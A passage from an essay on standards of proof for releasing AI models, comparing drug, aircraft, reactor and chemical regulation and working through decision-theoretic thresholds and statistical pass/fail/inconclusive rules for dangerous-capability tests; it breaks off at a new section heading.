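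Software makes the assumption harder to defend, because every copy has the same bugs. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in 1993 that neither testing nor the use of several independently written programs could demonstrate reliability at this level. The aviation industry doesn't try to calculate a failure rate for software. Its standard, DO-178C, demands more thorough development and checking as the consequences of a failure get worse. The formal target is a number, but part of the evidence for it is that engineers followed a careful process. (A later section on safety cases returns to how a reviewer might judge arguments of this kind.)

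### The Boeing 737 MAX

The standard also depends on which failures someone classifies as catastrophic. Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down. It relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In its safety assessment, Boeing classified an unwanted activation in normal flight as a "major" failure, two classes below "catastrophic". The guideline for major failures is one in 100,000 per flight hour, 10,000 times less strict than for catastrophic ones. A system in the major class can also depend on a single sensor.

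Boeing chose this class because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced the alarms that a faulty sensor would also set off. According to a congressional investigation, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and considered the result catastrophic.

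A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both cases, a false sensor reading repeatedly triggered MCAS. The one-in-a-billion requirement did not protect the passengers because Boeing had classified the failure as less severe than those the requirement covers. An AI developer could make the same mistake by adopting a strict standard for catastrophic risks and then classifying such a risk as less severe.

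The default for the 737 MAX worked much as it did for Makena. Boeing had to show that the aircraft was safe before selling it, but once it was in service, the FAA waited for evidence that it was unsafe. In December 2018, between the two crashes, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet might have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime. It had warned pilots about the problem and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Two days after the second crash, when China and the European Union had already grounded the aircraft, the FAA said that it had found no basis for doing so. It grounded the aircraft the next day, citing new evidence that linked the crashes.

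### Reactors and reasonable assurance

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed most American power reactors under a rule requiring "reasonable assurance" that the operator could run the plant without endangering public health and safety. The applicant has the burden of proof. A member of the public challenging a licence at a hearing must first raise a specific, supported objection, which is a burden of production. Once the NRC admits the objection, the applicant must answer it.

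The NRC has refused to define "reasonable assurance" as a number. Opponents of extending the licence of the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey argued that it should mean 95% confidence. The commission held in 2009 that it meant no particular percentage and depended on sound technical judgement in each case. Engineers calculate the chance of a meltdown for each plant, and the NRC uses those calculations, but the legal test contains no number. This leaves room for expert judgement about things the calculations omit, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to say when the NRC has set the standard too low.

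Regulators have sometimes granted permission in stages when the evidence was incomplete. In 1956 an expert advisory committee reported that there was not yet enough information to be sure that Fermi 1, a new type of reactor, could operate safely at its site near Detroit. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, let construction begin anyway, but required the company to prove the reactor safe before operating it. Trade unions sued, arguing that the regulator would be reluctant to refuse permission to operate once the company had spent a large sum on the plant. The Supreme Court upheld the construction permit in 1961, because the decision on whether to allow operation was legally separate and the company was building at its own risk.

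The reactor got its operating licence and partly melted down in 1966, when a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant, but nobody was hurt. The unions' worry about pressure on the regulator was reasonable, although one accident doesn't show that they were right. The same worry applies to any staged decision with expensive early stages. An AI company is in a similar position when its safety committee reviews a model that cost a billion dollars to train.

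### Chemicals in the United States

For a long time, American law treated industrial chemicals almost the opposite way from drugs. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days before making a new chemical. It did not have to test the chemical first, and if the EPA did nothing in that time, the company could start production. The agency could restrict a chemical it knew too little about only if it first found that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that many people would be exposed to it. It had to make a similar finding before ordering tests, so it needed some evidence of danger before it could demand more, and companies had little reason to volunteer any.

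Chemicals already on sale were even harder to restrict. In 1989, after ten years of work, the EPA issued a rule that would have banned nearly all asbestos products in stages. Manufacturers challenged it, and in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) a federal appeals court struck down most of it. The dispute was over whether the EPA had justified the ban, not whether asbestos causes cancer. The law required the agency to support its rule with substantial evidence and to choose the "least burdensome" measure that would deal with the risk. The court held that the EPA had compared a ban with doing nothing, had not properly examined the options in between, and had not considered whether the substitutes might be dangerous. The court also thought the cost of banning some products was unreasonable, since the agency's own figures implied $30–40 million for each life saved.

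The judges' concern about substitutes was reasonable, since replacing asbestos in brakes with something that worked less well could also kill people. But the ruling meant that the EPA had to justify a ban over every alternative, for every product. The agency didn't ban another existing chemical under that part of the law until after Congress rewrote it in 2016. It banned chrysotile, the only type of asbestos still imported, in 2024.

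The 2016 reform removed the "least burdensome" requirement and made it easier for the EPA to order tests. For new chemicals, it also changed what happens when the agency doesn't act. A company can no longer start production until the EPA has made one of three findings:

| Finding | What it triggers |
| --- | --- |
| The chemical presents an unreasonable risk | The EPA must ban or restrict it enough to remove that risk |
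| The information is insufficient for a reasoned evaluation, or the chemical may present an unreasonable risk, or exposure will be substantial | The EPA must issue an order that prohibits or limits it until better information is available |
| The chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk | The company can start production |

If the EPA misses its deadline, it must refund the company's fee, but the company still has to wait.

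The second finding is the closest thing in these regimes to a formal inconclusive verdict with its own consequences. The EPA often negotiates the order with the company. It might let production begin on the condition that workers have protective equipment, nothing is released into water, and the company makes only a limited amount before it supplies test results. The company can then start selling the chemical, and has a reason to do the tests if it wants to sell more. A weakness is that the law still doesn't require a standard set of tests at the start, so the EPA often has to estimate a new chemical's toxicity from similar ones, and the reliability of all three findings depends on those estimates.

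### No data, no market

The European Union's main chemicals law, REACH, has a rule headed "No data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance per year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency before selling it. The duty took effect in June 2008, but substances already on the market had later deadlines, the last in 2018. The registration must include information about the substance's hazards, and the law requires more information for larger quantities.

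This requirement is much weaker than the drug rule, though the slogan makes them sound alike. The agency first checks that the file is complete, not that the substance is safe or the studies are sound. If the company hears no objection within three weeks, it can go ahead. In court terms, this is mainly a burden of production. The agency later examines some files in depth and can demand more tests, usually while the substance stays on sale.

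For some of the most hazardous substances, REACH puts the burden of proof on the company. Once the EU has put a substance on its authorisation list, a company needs permission for each use. To get it, the company has to show that it can adequately control the risk, or that the benefits to society outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists. If it shows neither, it has to stop using the substance after a set date.

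A law that required AI developers to publish test results before release could resemble either half of REACH, depending on whether anyone had the power to find the results inadequate. (The debate over modelling AI law on drug approval comes later.)

### A third verdict with no action attached

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, judges whether substances and activities cause cancer in humans. It sorts them into groups, from "carcinogenic" through "probably" and "possibly" carcinogenic to Group 3, "not classifiable". Nearly half of everything it has evaluated is in Group 3. IARC warns that a Group 3 classification doesn't mean something is safe, and often means that important research is missing.

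IARC used to have a Group 4 for substances that were "probably not carcinogenic". Only caprolactam, a chemical used to make nylon, ever qualified. IARC dropped the group in 2019 and moved caprolactam to Group 3. Experts can now add a sentence saying that a well-studied substance shows no sign of causing cancer, but it still goes in the same group as substances that hardly anyone has studied, so someone who looks only at the group can't tell the two apart.

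IARC has no power to ban anything, and its Group 3 classification ("not classifiable") doesn't oblige anyone to run another study. That is defensible for a scientific body, because it can describe the evidence honestly without worrying about the consequences of a ban. Each national regulator applies its own default, so the same Group 3 substance might need a safety assessment in one country and face no restriction in another.

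### The regimes compared

The table shows who bears the burden of proof separately from what happens when the evidence falls short. Manufacturers bear the burden in most rows, but an inconclusive result can lead to refusal, restricted use or continued sale.

| Regime | Who bears the burden | Standard | Usual evidence | If the evidence is insufficient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US medicines | Company | "Substantial evidence" that the drug works, and benefits that outweigh its risks | One or two controlled trials, plus safety data | No sale, but the company can resubmit |
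| US accelerated approval | Company | Substantial evidence of an effect "reasonably likely" to predict benefit | A trial with an early or indirect measure, then a confirmatory trial | Sale continues until the FDA withdraws approval |
| US airliners | Manufacturer | Catastrophic failures "extremely improbable" | Tests of parts, calculations, and checks on how engineers wrote the software | No certificate. Once in service, the aircraft flies until the FAA grounds it |
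| US reactors | Applicant | "Reasonable assurance" of safety | Engineering analysis and expert review | No operating licence, though the regulator may allow construction |
| New US chemicals before 2016 | EPA | The chemical may present an unreasonable risk, or exposure will be substantial | Whatever the company had, and comparison with similar chemicals | Production starts after 90 days |
| New US chemicals since 2016 | Company, in effect | "Not likely to present an unreasonable risk" | Much the same as before, plus any tests the EPA orders | An order prohibiting or limiting the chemical |
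| Existing US chemicals before 2016 | EPA | Substantial evidence of unreasonable risk, and the least burdensome remedy | Studies of harm, costs and alternatives | Sale continues |
| EU chemical registration | Company, mainly to produce data | A complete file | Hazard data that increase with the quantity sold | No sale if the file is incomplete. If it is complete but weak, sale usually continues while the agency asks for more |
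| IARC | Nobody | Strength of the evidence that something causes cancer | Published studies of people, animals and biological mechanisms | "Not classifiable", with no required action |

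## Setting the standard from the costs of being wrong

Most of the standards described so far come from statutes, precedent or custom. Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, offers a way to calculate a standard of proof from the harm each kind of mistake would do.

Let p be the probability that a model is unsafe, H the harm of a false clearance, and B the benefit lost through a false hold. H is an average, since an unsafe model might cause a disaster or might, with luck, cause nothing. It is also net of any good the unsafe model would do. If the developer releases the model, the expected loss is pH. If the developer holds it back, the expected loss is (1 − p)B. Release is better when pH is smaller than (1 − p)B, which is the same as

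p < B/(B + H).

So the answer depends on how many times worse a false clearance is than a false hold.

| H/B | Largest acceptable chance that the model is unsafe | Confidence in safety required |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 9 | 10% | 90% |
| 99 | 1% | 99% |
| 999 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

The idea came to this debate from law. In 1968 the legal scholar John Kaplan argued that a juror should convict when the expected harm of acquitting is greater than the expected harm of convicting. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13: Kaplan, "Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process"* gives his formula, which is the one above with different letters. Judges who put proof beyond reasonable doubt at 90% are therefore acting as if convicting an innocent person were nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. Kaplan thought the required probability should vary with the crime and even with the defendant.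 Courts don't allow that, but a release board could set a different standard for each model.

High stakes alone don't justify a high standard. Kaplow (2012) points out in *Burden of Proof* that multiplying the consequences on both sides by the same number doesn't change which side is larger. If a new model could do ten times as much harm as its predecessor and ten times as much good, the confidence required to release it stays the same.

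The standard also depends on whose losses are counted. Suppose H is 99 times B for society as a whole, but the developer would bear only a tenth of the harm and keep all of the benefit. A developer counting only its own losses and benefits would then set the standard at about 91% instead of 99%, even if everyone agreed about the evidence.

### Paying for another test

A developer that is unsure can also run another test. Suppose it costs c, including the staff, the computing time and the benefit lost while users wait, and suppose it would settle the matter for certain. The developer holds the model back during the test and then makes the right decision, so the only loss is c. Releasing at once is better than testing when pH is below c, and withholding for good is better when (1 − p)B is below c. That gives three zones:

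- release if p is below c/H
- withhold if p is above 1 − c/B
- test if p is in between

If B = 1, H = 99 and c = 0.1, a developer with no test available should release the model if p is below 1%. With the test available, it should release the model immediately only if p is below about 0.1%, so the confidence required for immediate release rises from 99% to about 99.9%. It should withhold the model without testing only if p is above 90%. Between those figures, it should test, because c is small compared with the loss from either mistake. If c were above 0.99, nearly as large as the loss from giving up the model altogether, testing would not be worthwhile at any value of p.

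Unlike the two-way rule, this one depends on the size of the stakes. If H and B both grow tenfold and the test costs the same, the testing zone widens at both ends. A more powerful model may not need a higher standard of proof for the final decision, but it justifies spending more on testing.

*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) derives a rule with the same structure for pattern-recognition systems that can decline to classify an item. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) restates the rule for two categories. If every error costs 1 and abstaining costs c, the system should answer yes when the probability of yes is above 1 − c, answer no when it is below c, and otherwise abstain. This matches the rule above when B and H both equal 1.

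### When the test can be wrong

Real tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose this one passes 10% of unsafe models and fails 10% of safe ones, and the developer acts on the result. The table gives the expected loss from each option, still with B = 1, H = 99 and c = 0.1.

| Chance the model is unsafe | Release now | Withhold | Perfect test | Test that errs 10% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
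| 0.05% | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.5% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 5% | 4.95 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 9.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.18 |
| 95% | 94.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 9.51 |

The testing zone shrinks from 0.1–90% to about 0.2–7%, with most of the change at the upper end. If p is 10%, passing the flawed test lowers it only to 1.2%, which is still above the 1% limit for release. The developer would withhold the model whatever the result, so this test isn't worth running on its own.

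If the developer ran a second test whose errors were independent of the first's, a model that passed both would have about a 0.14% chance of being unsafe, and the developer could release it. But the second pass would add very little evidence if both tests missed the same problems. The FDA has the same concern about two identical drug trials.

After each test, the developer updates p and faces the same three options again. Eventually no remaining test is worth running, and the two-way rule applies. The standard for release is therefore stricter before that point than after it. If a model has a 0.5% chance of being unsafe, the developer should not release it while a good, cheap test is available, but should release it once no remaining test is worth running.

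### When nobody knows the numbers

For an AI model, estimates of p and H may be wrong by a factor of a hundred or more. Chow's rule has a similar problem because it requires exact probabilities, which are impossible to obtain in practice according to *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018). *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule stops giving the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors. The costs are also hard to agree on. *Re-thinking the criminal standard of proof* finds that after more than half a century, legal scholars still disagree about how good or bad each trial outcome is, and even about which equation to use.

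A decision-maker needs to know only which side of the threshold p is on. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* makes this point about Chow's rule. If the threshold is 80%, it makes no difference whether the probability is 88% or 96%. Suppose a board thinks that H is between 100 and 10,000 times B, which puts the threshold for p between 1% and 0.01%. The board should not release the model if every member puts p above 2%, and should release it if every member puts p below 0.005%, even if the members disagree about the exact values.

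This reply fails if estimates of p range from, say, 0.05% to 0.5%, because those values fall inside the disputed range. This may well be usual for the most dangerous abilities, and the formula then can't settle the decision. It can still expose a contradiction. A board that asks for 90% confidence is acting as if a false clearance were at most nine times as bad as a false hold. If the same board believes that a false clearance could kill thousands of people and a false hold would delay a slightly better chatbot, it has to change either its standard or its view of those harms.

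### Releases that nobody can undo

Because a developer can't recall published weights, H is higher for publishing them than for hosting the model on its own servers. Suppose H is 99 for publishing, and the developer would notice a problem with a hosted model and shut it down after a tenth of the harm had occurred. H is then 9.9 for hosting, and the largest acceptable p is about 9%, compared with 1% for publishing. At a p of 5%, the developer could offer the model as a service but should not publish the weights.

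Waiting is also valuable when a decision can't be reversed. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a wilderness when the future benefits were uncertain. Preserving it leaves open the choice to develop it later, after learning more, but development can't be undone. They called the extra value of keeping the choice open "quasi-option value". The OECD lists uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn as the three conditions for it.

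Under the two-way rule, B/(B + H) ignores the value of waiting. At a p of 0.5%, that rule favours publishing the weights immediately, with an expected loss of about 0.5. If other people's research would settle the question within a year, and a year's delay added a loss of only 0.1, waiting would be better by about 0.4. The calculation is the same as for a test, so the three-zone rule already includes the value of waiting, as long as the developer treats waiting as one of the options. Raising H as well, to be careful about irreversibility, would count that value twice.

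The argument for waiting also has limits. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. Some facts about an AI model can probably be learned only when people use it, so holding it back delays learning them. The developer might learn more by releasing it to a small group than by waiting longer. In *Information and the concept of option value* (1989), Hanemann showed that when the choice is all or nothing, the option value can't exceed the value of the information. So a developer that expects to learn nothing new can't use irreversibility as a reason to keep waiting. Delay can also do irreversible harm, as when a patient dies before a drug is approved.

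### Precaution and the cost of delay

The precautionary principle offers a simpler way to deal with doubt. Its weak versions hold only that a lack of certainty is no excuse for doing nothing. A 1998 meeting of environmentalists, scientists and officials at Wingspread, Wisconsin, adopted a strong version, under which the proponent of an activity "should bear the burden of proof" whenever the activity threatens health or the environment.

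Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, accepts the weak versions of the principle but argues that the strong one gives no guidance. If it forbids any step that might cause serious harm, it forbids both an activity and a ban on that activity. Banning nuclear power, for example, may lead a country to burn more coal, and years of extra drug testing keep good medicines from patients as well as bad ones. Sunstein thinks the strong version seems to give guidance only because people focus on one of the risks. New risks also tend to frighten people more than familiar ones, even when the familiar ones are larger.

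This is a strong objection to a rule that leaves B out. If B is zero, p would have to be below zero, and no model could qualify. The objection has much less force against the expected-cost rule, because B includes the harm of delay. If a model would help doctors diagnose a disease, the harm to patients who go undiagnosed while the developer holds it back belongs in B. Including that harm may still leave the answer unchanged. When H is 10,000 times B, doubling B only raises the largest acceptable p from 0.01% to 0.02%.

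A defender of precaution could reply that expected costs give too little weight to catastrophes. Sunstein describes a choice between losing $20 for certain and a 1% chance of losing $1,980. The gamble costs only $19.80 on average, but most people would rather lose the $20. People buy insurance for the same reason. A board that shares this attitude can give very large losses extra weight within H, which raises the standard but doesn't make it infinite.

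Sunstein also suggests matching the response to the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, somewhat stronger evidence a public warning, and still stronger evidence legal controls. This resembles the three-zone rule but has more than one step between doing nothing and a ban.

### How the standard changes what people build

Kaplow makes a more basic objection, that the formula only covers how to decide an existing case, while most law exists to influence what people do before they reach a court. A lower standard of proof deters more harmful acts, because offenders are more likely to lose. It also discourages harmless acts that a court might mistake for harmful ones. Kaplow argues that the best standard balances these two effects and has almost nothing to do with the probability that a particular defendant is guilty.

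Requiring stronger proof of guilt can lead to more convictions of innocent people. Each innocent suspect is less likely to be convicted, but if the higher standard weakens deterrence and crime rises, there will be more investigations and more innocent suspects.

The best reply comes from Kaplow's own article, which treats licences and drug approvals separately. When an authority decides whether to allow a future activity, the truth about that activity matters directly, and the authority should weigh expected harms and benefits as a doctor does when choosing a treatment. In Kaplow's example, a driving examiner should want to be more certain about someone who will carry hazardous cargo than about someone who will drive an ordinary car. The same reasoning applies to releasing an AI model, since that is also a decision about whether to allow a future activity.

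It isn't purely of that kind, though, because developers know the standard when they decide what to train and how carefully to test it. Tetenov's *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives* (2017) studies the same problem in medicine, where companies pay for the trials that regulators use to judge their drugs. Suppose that a release review costs a developer $1 million and that release would earn it $100 million. A developer with an unsafe model would gain on average by applying if the model's chance of passing was above 1%. The flawed test in the table, which passes 10% of unsafe models, would therefore attract more of them, and p would rise for every model under review. A stricter standard would discourage those applications. But if it were so strict that even a safe model couldn't pass, developers would have no reason to make their models safe.

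For mixed cases like this, Kaplow recommends a weighted average of the two calculations. That seems right in principle, although the weights would be very hard to estimate. Meanwhile a board could use the expected-cost rule for the model in front of it and ask separately whether the rule would reward developers for careless work. (A rival's release may also change B and H, which a later section considers.)

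### Error rates for drug trials

The most detailed attempt to apply this approach concerns medicines. In a typical trial, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing, whether it is for a mild condition or a fatal one. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculates the error rate that would minimise expected harm for each of 25 of the most lethal diseases. For pancreatic cancer the best rate was between 23.9% and 27.8%, roughly ten times the usual one. For prostate cancer it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, so the usual rate was too lenient.

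*Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), an earlier version, sets out the method. It scores severity from 0 for no loss of health to 1 for death, using American data on deaths and disability. The harm from approving a useless drug is its side effects, which score 0.07 per patient for every disease. The harm from rejecting a drug that works is the severity of the disease. The model also counts the harm of giving a useless drug to people in the trial and of delaying a good one for everybody else. It then finds the trial size and pass mark that minimize expected harm, assuming that half of the drugs tested work.

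| Disease | Severity | Best error rate | Patients in each half of the trial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% | 1,633 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

These error rates give the chance that a useless drug would pass, whereas p is the chance that a particular drug is useless, given its results. The threshold for p is still B/(B + H). For pancreatic cancer, B is 0.71 and H is 0.07, so the threshold is 91%. A drug that only just passed would have a 91% chance of being useless. Most successful drugs would pass by a wider margin, and about 22% of all approved drugs would be useless.

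That 91% is hard to accept, and it rests on assumptions that favor approving new drugs. The model counts the whole burden of the disease as the harm from rejecting a working drug, although few cancer drugs are cures. It leaves out what patients and insurers would spend on useless drugs, and it ignores that a lenient standard would encourage companies to test weak candidates. The assumption that half of the drugs work matters even more. If only one in ten worked, the same model would give an error rate of about 4% for pancreatic cancer, not far from the usual 2.5%. The ranking of diseases is more believable than the individual figures, because it depends mainly on which diseases are worse.

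Montazerhodjat and Lo also worked backwards to find the disease for which a conventional trial would be ideal. It would have a severity of only about 0.02 to 0.04 and affect between 15,000 and 25,000 Americans. None of the 25 diseases fits that description.

The FDA has moved partway towards this kind of reasoning. In January 2026 it issued draft guidance on Bayesian methods for drug trials, which combine a trial's results with earlier evidence to calculate the probability that a drug works. Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (2026) notes that makers of medical devices have had similar guidance since 2010. But *fda guidance on bayesian clinical trials* (2026) points out with some disappointment that the draft's first method for designing a trial is to calibrate it to the conventional error rate. A company that uses this method can calculate p, but the pass mark still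 doesn't depend on how bad the disease is.

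## How test results yield pass, fail or inconclusive

A board that has chosen a standard of proof still needs a rule for turning test results into a verdict. The usual rule starts with a limit, which is the highest rate at which the board would tolerate the model succeeding at some dangerous task. Testers have the model attempt the task a set number of times. From the number of successes they calculate a lower and an upper bound on the model's true success rate, and compare both with the limit:

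- pass if the upper bound is below the limit
- fail if the lower bound is above the limit
- inconclusive if the limit lies between the two bounds

If the model's true success rate were at the 95% upper bound, it would succeed as rarely as it did in the test, or more rarely, only 5% of the time. Higher rates would make the result even less likely, so the testers rule them out. Similarly, if the true rate were at the 95% lower bound, the model would succeed as often as it did, or more often, only 5% of the time, so the testers rule out lower rates. The limit on the success rate is part of the claim being tested, while the 95% confidence level is the standard of proof for that claim.

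*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) sets out this rule for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. Here a higher rate is better, so the lower bound has to clear the threshold. Suppose an agent must succeed at least 85% of the time. If it succeeds in 45 of 50 trials, the bounds are about 79% and 96%, and the verdict is inconclusive. At the same 90% success rate, the verdict is still inconclusive after 100 trials, but after 200 the lower bound is just above 85% and the agent passes. *Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning* (2026) uses the labels "supported", "refuted" and "inconclusive" in a similar rule, so that nobody automatically reads a small sample as a success or a failure.

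### When the model never succeeds

The arithmetic is simplest when every attempt fails. A model with a success rate of p fails n independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for p gives the upper bound on p, which is close to 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

| Attempts, all failed | Upper bound at 95% confidence |
| --- | --- |
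| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | Just under 1% |
| 2,995 | Just under 0.1% |
| 29,956 | Just under 0.01% |

Lowering the limit tenfold takes ten times as many attempts, while raising the standard of proof from 95% to 99% confidence takes only about 50% more. Ruling out a 1% rate takes 299 clean attempts at 95% confidence and 459 at 99%.

Testers need an exact formula here. Many evaluations use a textbook approximation based on the bell curve, but *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, advises against it for fewer than a few hundred data points. If a model fails all 20 attempts, the approximation gives a margin of error of zero, as if those failures had proved that the model could never succeed.

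A test of 50 attempts cannot yield a pass at a 1% limit, because even zero successes would leave an upper bound of 5.8% on the success rate. A developer could work this out before running the test. The table shows which numbers of successes lead to each verdict at that limit, with each bound at 95% confidence.

| Attempts | Pass | Inconclusive | Fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | Never | 0–2 | 3 or more |
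| 100 | Never | 0–3 | 4 or more |
| 299 | 0 | 1–6 | 7 or more |
| 1,000 | 0–4 | 5–15 | 16 or more |

A model can pass a test of 299 attempts, but a single success makes the result inconclusive. Even a model with a true rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the 1% limit, would have about a 26% chance of at least one success. With 1,000 attempts, that model would almost always pass. A model with a true rate of 0.5% would pass only 44% of the time with 1,000 attempts, because it takes more evidence to distinguish it from a model at 1%.

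Of the eight public test sets Kaur examined, seven had at least the 299 prompts needed for a 1% limit, but even the largest, with 2,100, had too few for a 0.1% limit. A model with a true harmful-response rate of 0.1% would have a 59% chance of giving no harmful responses to the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used set.

How far a clean test should reassure a board depends on what the board believed beforehand, as with a successful drug trial. Suppose an unsafe model succeeds 1% of the time and a safe one 0.1%, and the model under test fails 299 times in a row. A board that started at even odds should put the chance that the model is unsafe at about 6%, while one that started 90% sure it was unsafe should put the chance at about 38%. A board that sets its standard from the consequences of being wrong, as in the previous section, needs this probability as well as the bound.

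### An inconclusive verdict from 2026

*AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested whether AI models know Australian clinical rules, such as which medicines the government subsidises. Before running any model, Epstein set a rule based on the best performer's score. Models would fail if the whole interval around that score lay below a threshold, and pass if it lay above. If the interval included the threshold, the test would need more questions.

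GPT-6 Astra Pro answered 127 of 137 questions correctly, or 92.7%, with an interval from 87.1% to 96.0%. The verdict was undecided because the interval included the 95% threshold. Epstein estimates that if the model kept scoring 92.7%, it would take about 350 questions to put the whole interval below the threshold. With 137 questions, a pass would have required at least 136 correct answers.

The case also shows how easily a verdict near the threshold can change. One answer key was out of date. Before Epstein corrected it, one more wrong key among the answers marked correct would have changed the verdict from "undecided" to "fail", and after the correction it would take two. Epstein had also raised the threshold from 90% to 95% after seeing earlier results. This didn't affect the final verdict, because the interval contains both figures, but a developer could easily move a threshold to suit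 itself. Epstein discloses the change and gives a clinical reason for it, but an outsider could not check a threshold that a company had never published.

### Why "no significant difference" is not a pass

A non-significant result may only mean that the study was too small, as with the cancer findings that Pawel and colleagues re-examined. An ordinary significance test starts from the assumption of no effect, and a small study rarely provides enough evidence to reject it.

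Suppose an old model succeeds at a harmful task in 2 of 50 attempts and its successor in 5 of 50. The difference isn't significant, since chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 22% of the time. But the results are also compatible with the new model succeeding about 15 percentage points more often. A developer couldn't justifiably announce that the new model was "no more dangerous", because the test was too small to rule out an increase of that size.

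A non-inferiority test starts from the opposite assumption, that the new model is worse by at least a stated margin, and the tester needs enough evidence to reject it. With a margin of 5 points, the 50 attempts above are inconclusive, because the data fit both an improvement of 3 points and a deterioration of 15. If both models had a true success rate of 4%, the developer would need roughly 190 attempts with each for an 80% chance of a pass.

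An equivalence test shows that two things differ by less than a set margin in either direction. Developers often compress a model so that it runs more cheaply and then report that it performs as well as the original. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) audited such claims, applying its own margin of 2 percentage points because none of the sources had declared one. Its rule for planning a test is that a 90% interval should fit inside the margin, which is the same as two one-sided tests with a 5% error rate each. Testers have to set the margin before they see the data, since almost any result looks equivalent if the margin is wide enough.

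A test's starting assumption determines who bears the burden of proof. A small study favours the developer in an ordinary test, which presumes the model harmless until somebody shows otherwise, but leaves the developer with nothing proved in a non-inferiority test, which presumes the opposite. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, puts the burden on the negative claim. The developer has to reject the hypothesis that the model's true success rate is at or above the limit, which is another form of the upper-bound rule. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied this test to published evaluation data and found that several widely cited evaluations reporting no dangerous ability had too few trials for the thresholds their policy claims implied.

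Some rules fall between these two approaches. To check whether an updated agent has got worse, Bhardwaj passes it if the difference is not significant and the test was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a serious decline. This is far better than relying on non-significance alone, but it can pass an agent without ruling out the decline that the test was designed to detect. Suppose the test had a 90% chance of detecting a 10-point drop, and testers observe a 5-point drop. The result isn't significant, so the agent passes, although the upper bound on the drop is about 10.6 points. For a safety claim, a non-inferiority test is the better choice.

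### Testing until the evidence is strong enough

A test with a fixed number of trials wastes some of them when the answer becomes clear early. The statistician Abraham Wald devised a test in which the tester decides after every trial whether to accept the hypothesis, reject it or continue testing.

The tester chooses two success rates, say 1% for an unsafe model and 0.1% for a safe one. After each attempt, the tester calculates how many times more probable the results so far would be from the safe model than from the unsafe one. This ratio starts at 1. Every failed attempt multiplies it by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and every success multiplies it by 0.1. The model passes if the ratio reaches 19 and fails if it drops to 1/19. Between those boundaries, the tester continues testing. The boundaries limit the chance of passing an unsafe model to about 5%, and likewise the chance of failing a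 safe one.

A model that never succeeds passes after 326 attempts. One success adds about 250 to the number of attempts needed to pass, and two successes within the first 185 attempts fail the model. A fixed test with the same error rates would take 628 attempts and allow up to two successes. The sequential test takes about 400 attempts on average for a model whose true success rate is 0.1%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report a similar reduction with their own sequential test, which needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the ability is absent.

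The saving depends on the success rate that the tester uses to define a safe model. If that rate were 0.5% instead of 0.1%, a run with no successes would need 585 attempts to pass instead of 326. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) criticises an earlier proposal for testing driver-assistance systems because it derived the corresponding rate arbitrarily, even though the amount of testing depended heavily on it.

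Testers can't get the same benefit by repeatedly checking an ordinary test. A developer might plan 299 attempts at a 1% limit and see one success. A test of 473 attempts allows one success, so the developer runs another 174 and passes the model if none succeeds. A model whose true rate is exactly 1% now has a 7.6% chance of passing, instead of the 5% it would have under either test alone, and the chance keeps growing if the developer is willing to extend the test again. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) simulated studies of a treatment with no effect in which researchers kept checking and stopped at the first significant result. A false effect appeared in 37.6% of the studies. Epstein's rule has the same weakness, as he notes, because it calls for more questions without setting a maximum.

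In a sequential test, "continue" differs from an ordinary inconclusive verdict because the rule already specifies what happens next and what will end the testing. The test can still end without a pass or a fail if the budget runs out or the launch date arrives, so the tester should fix that stopping point in advance too.

### Testing for many abilities at once

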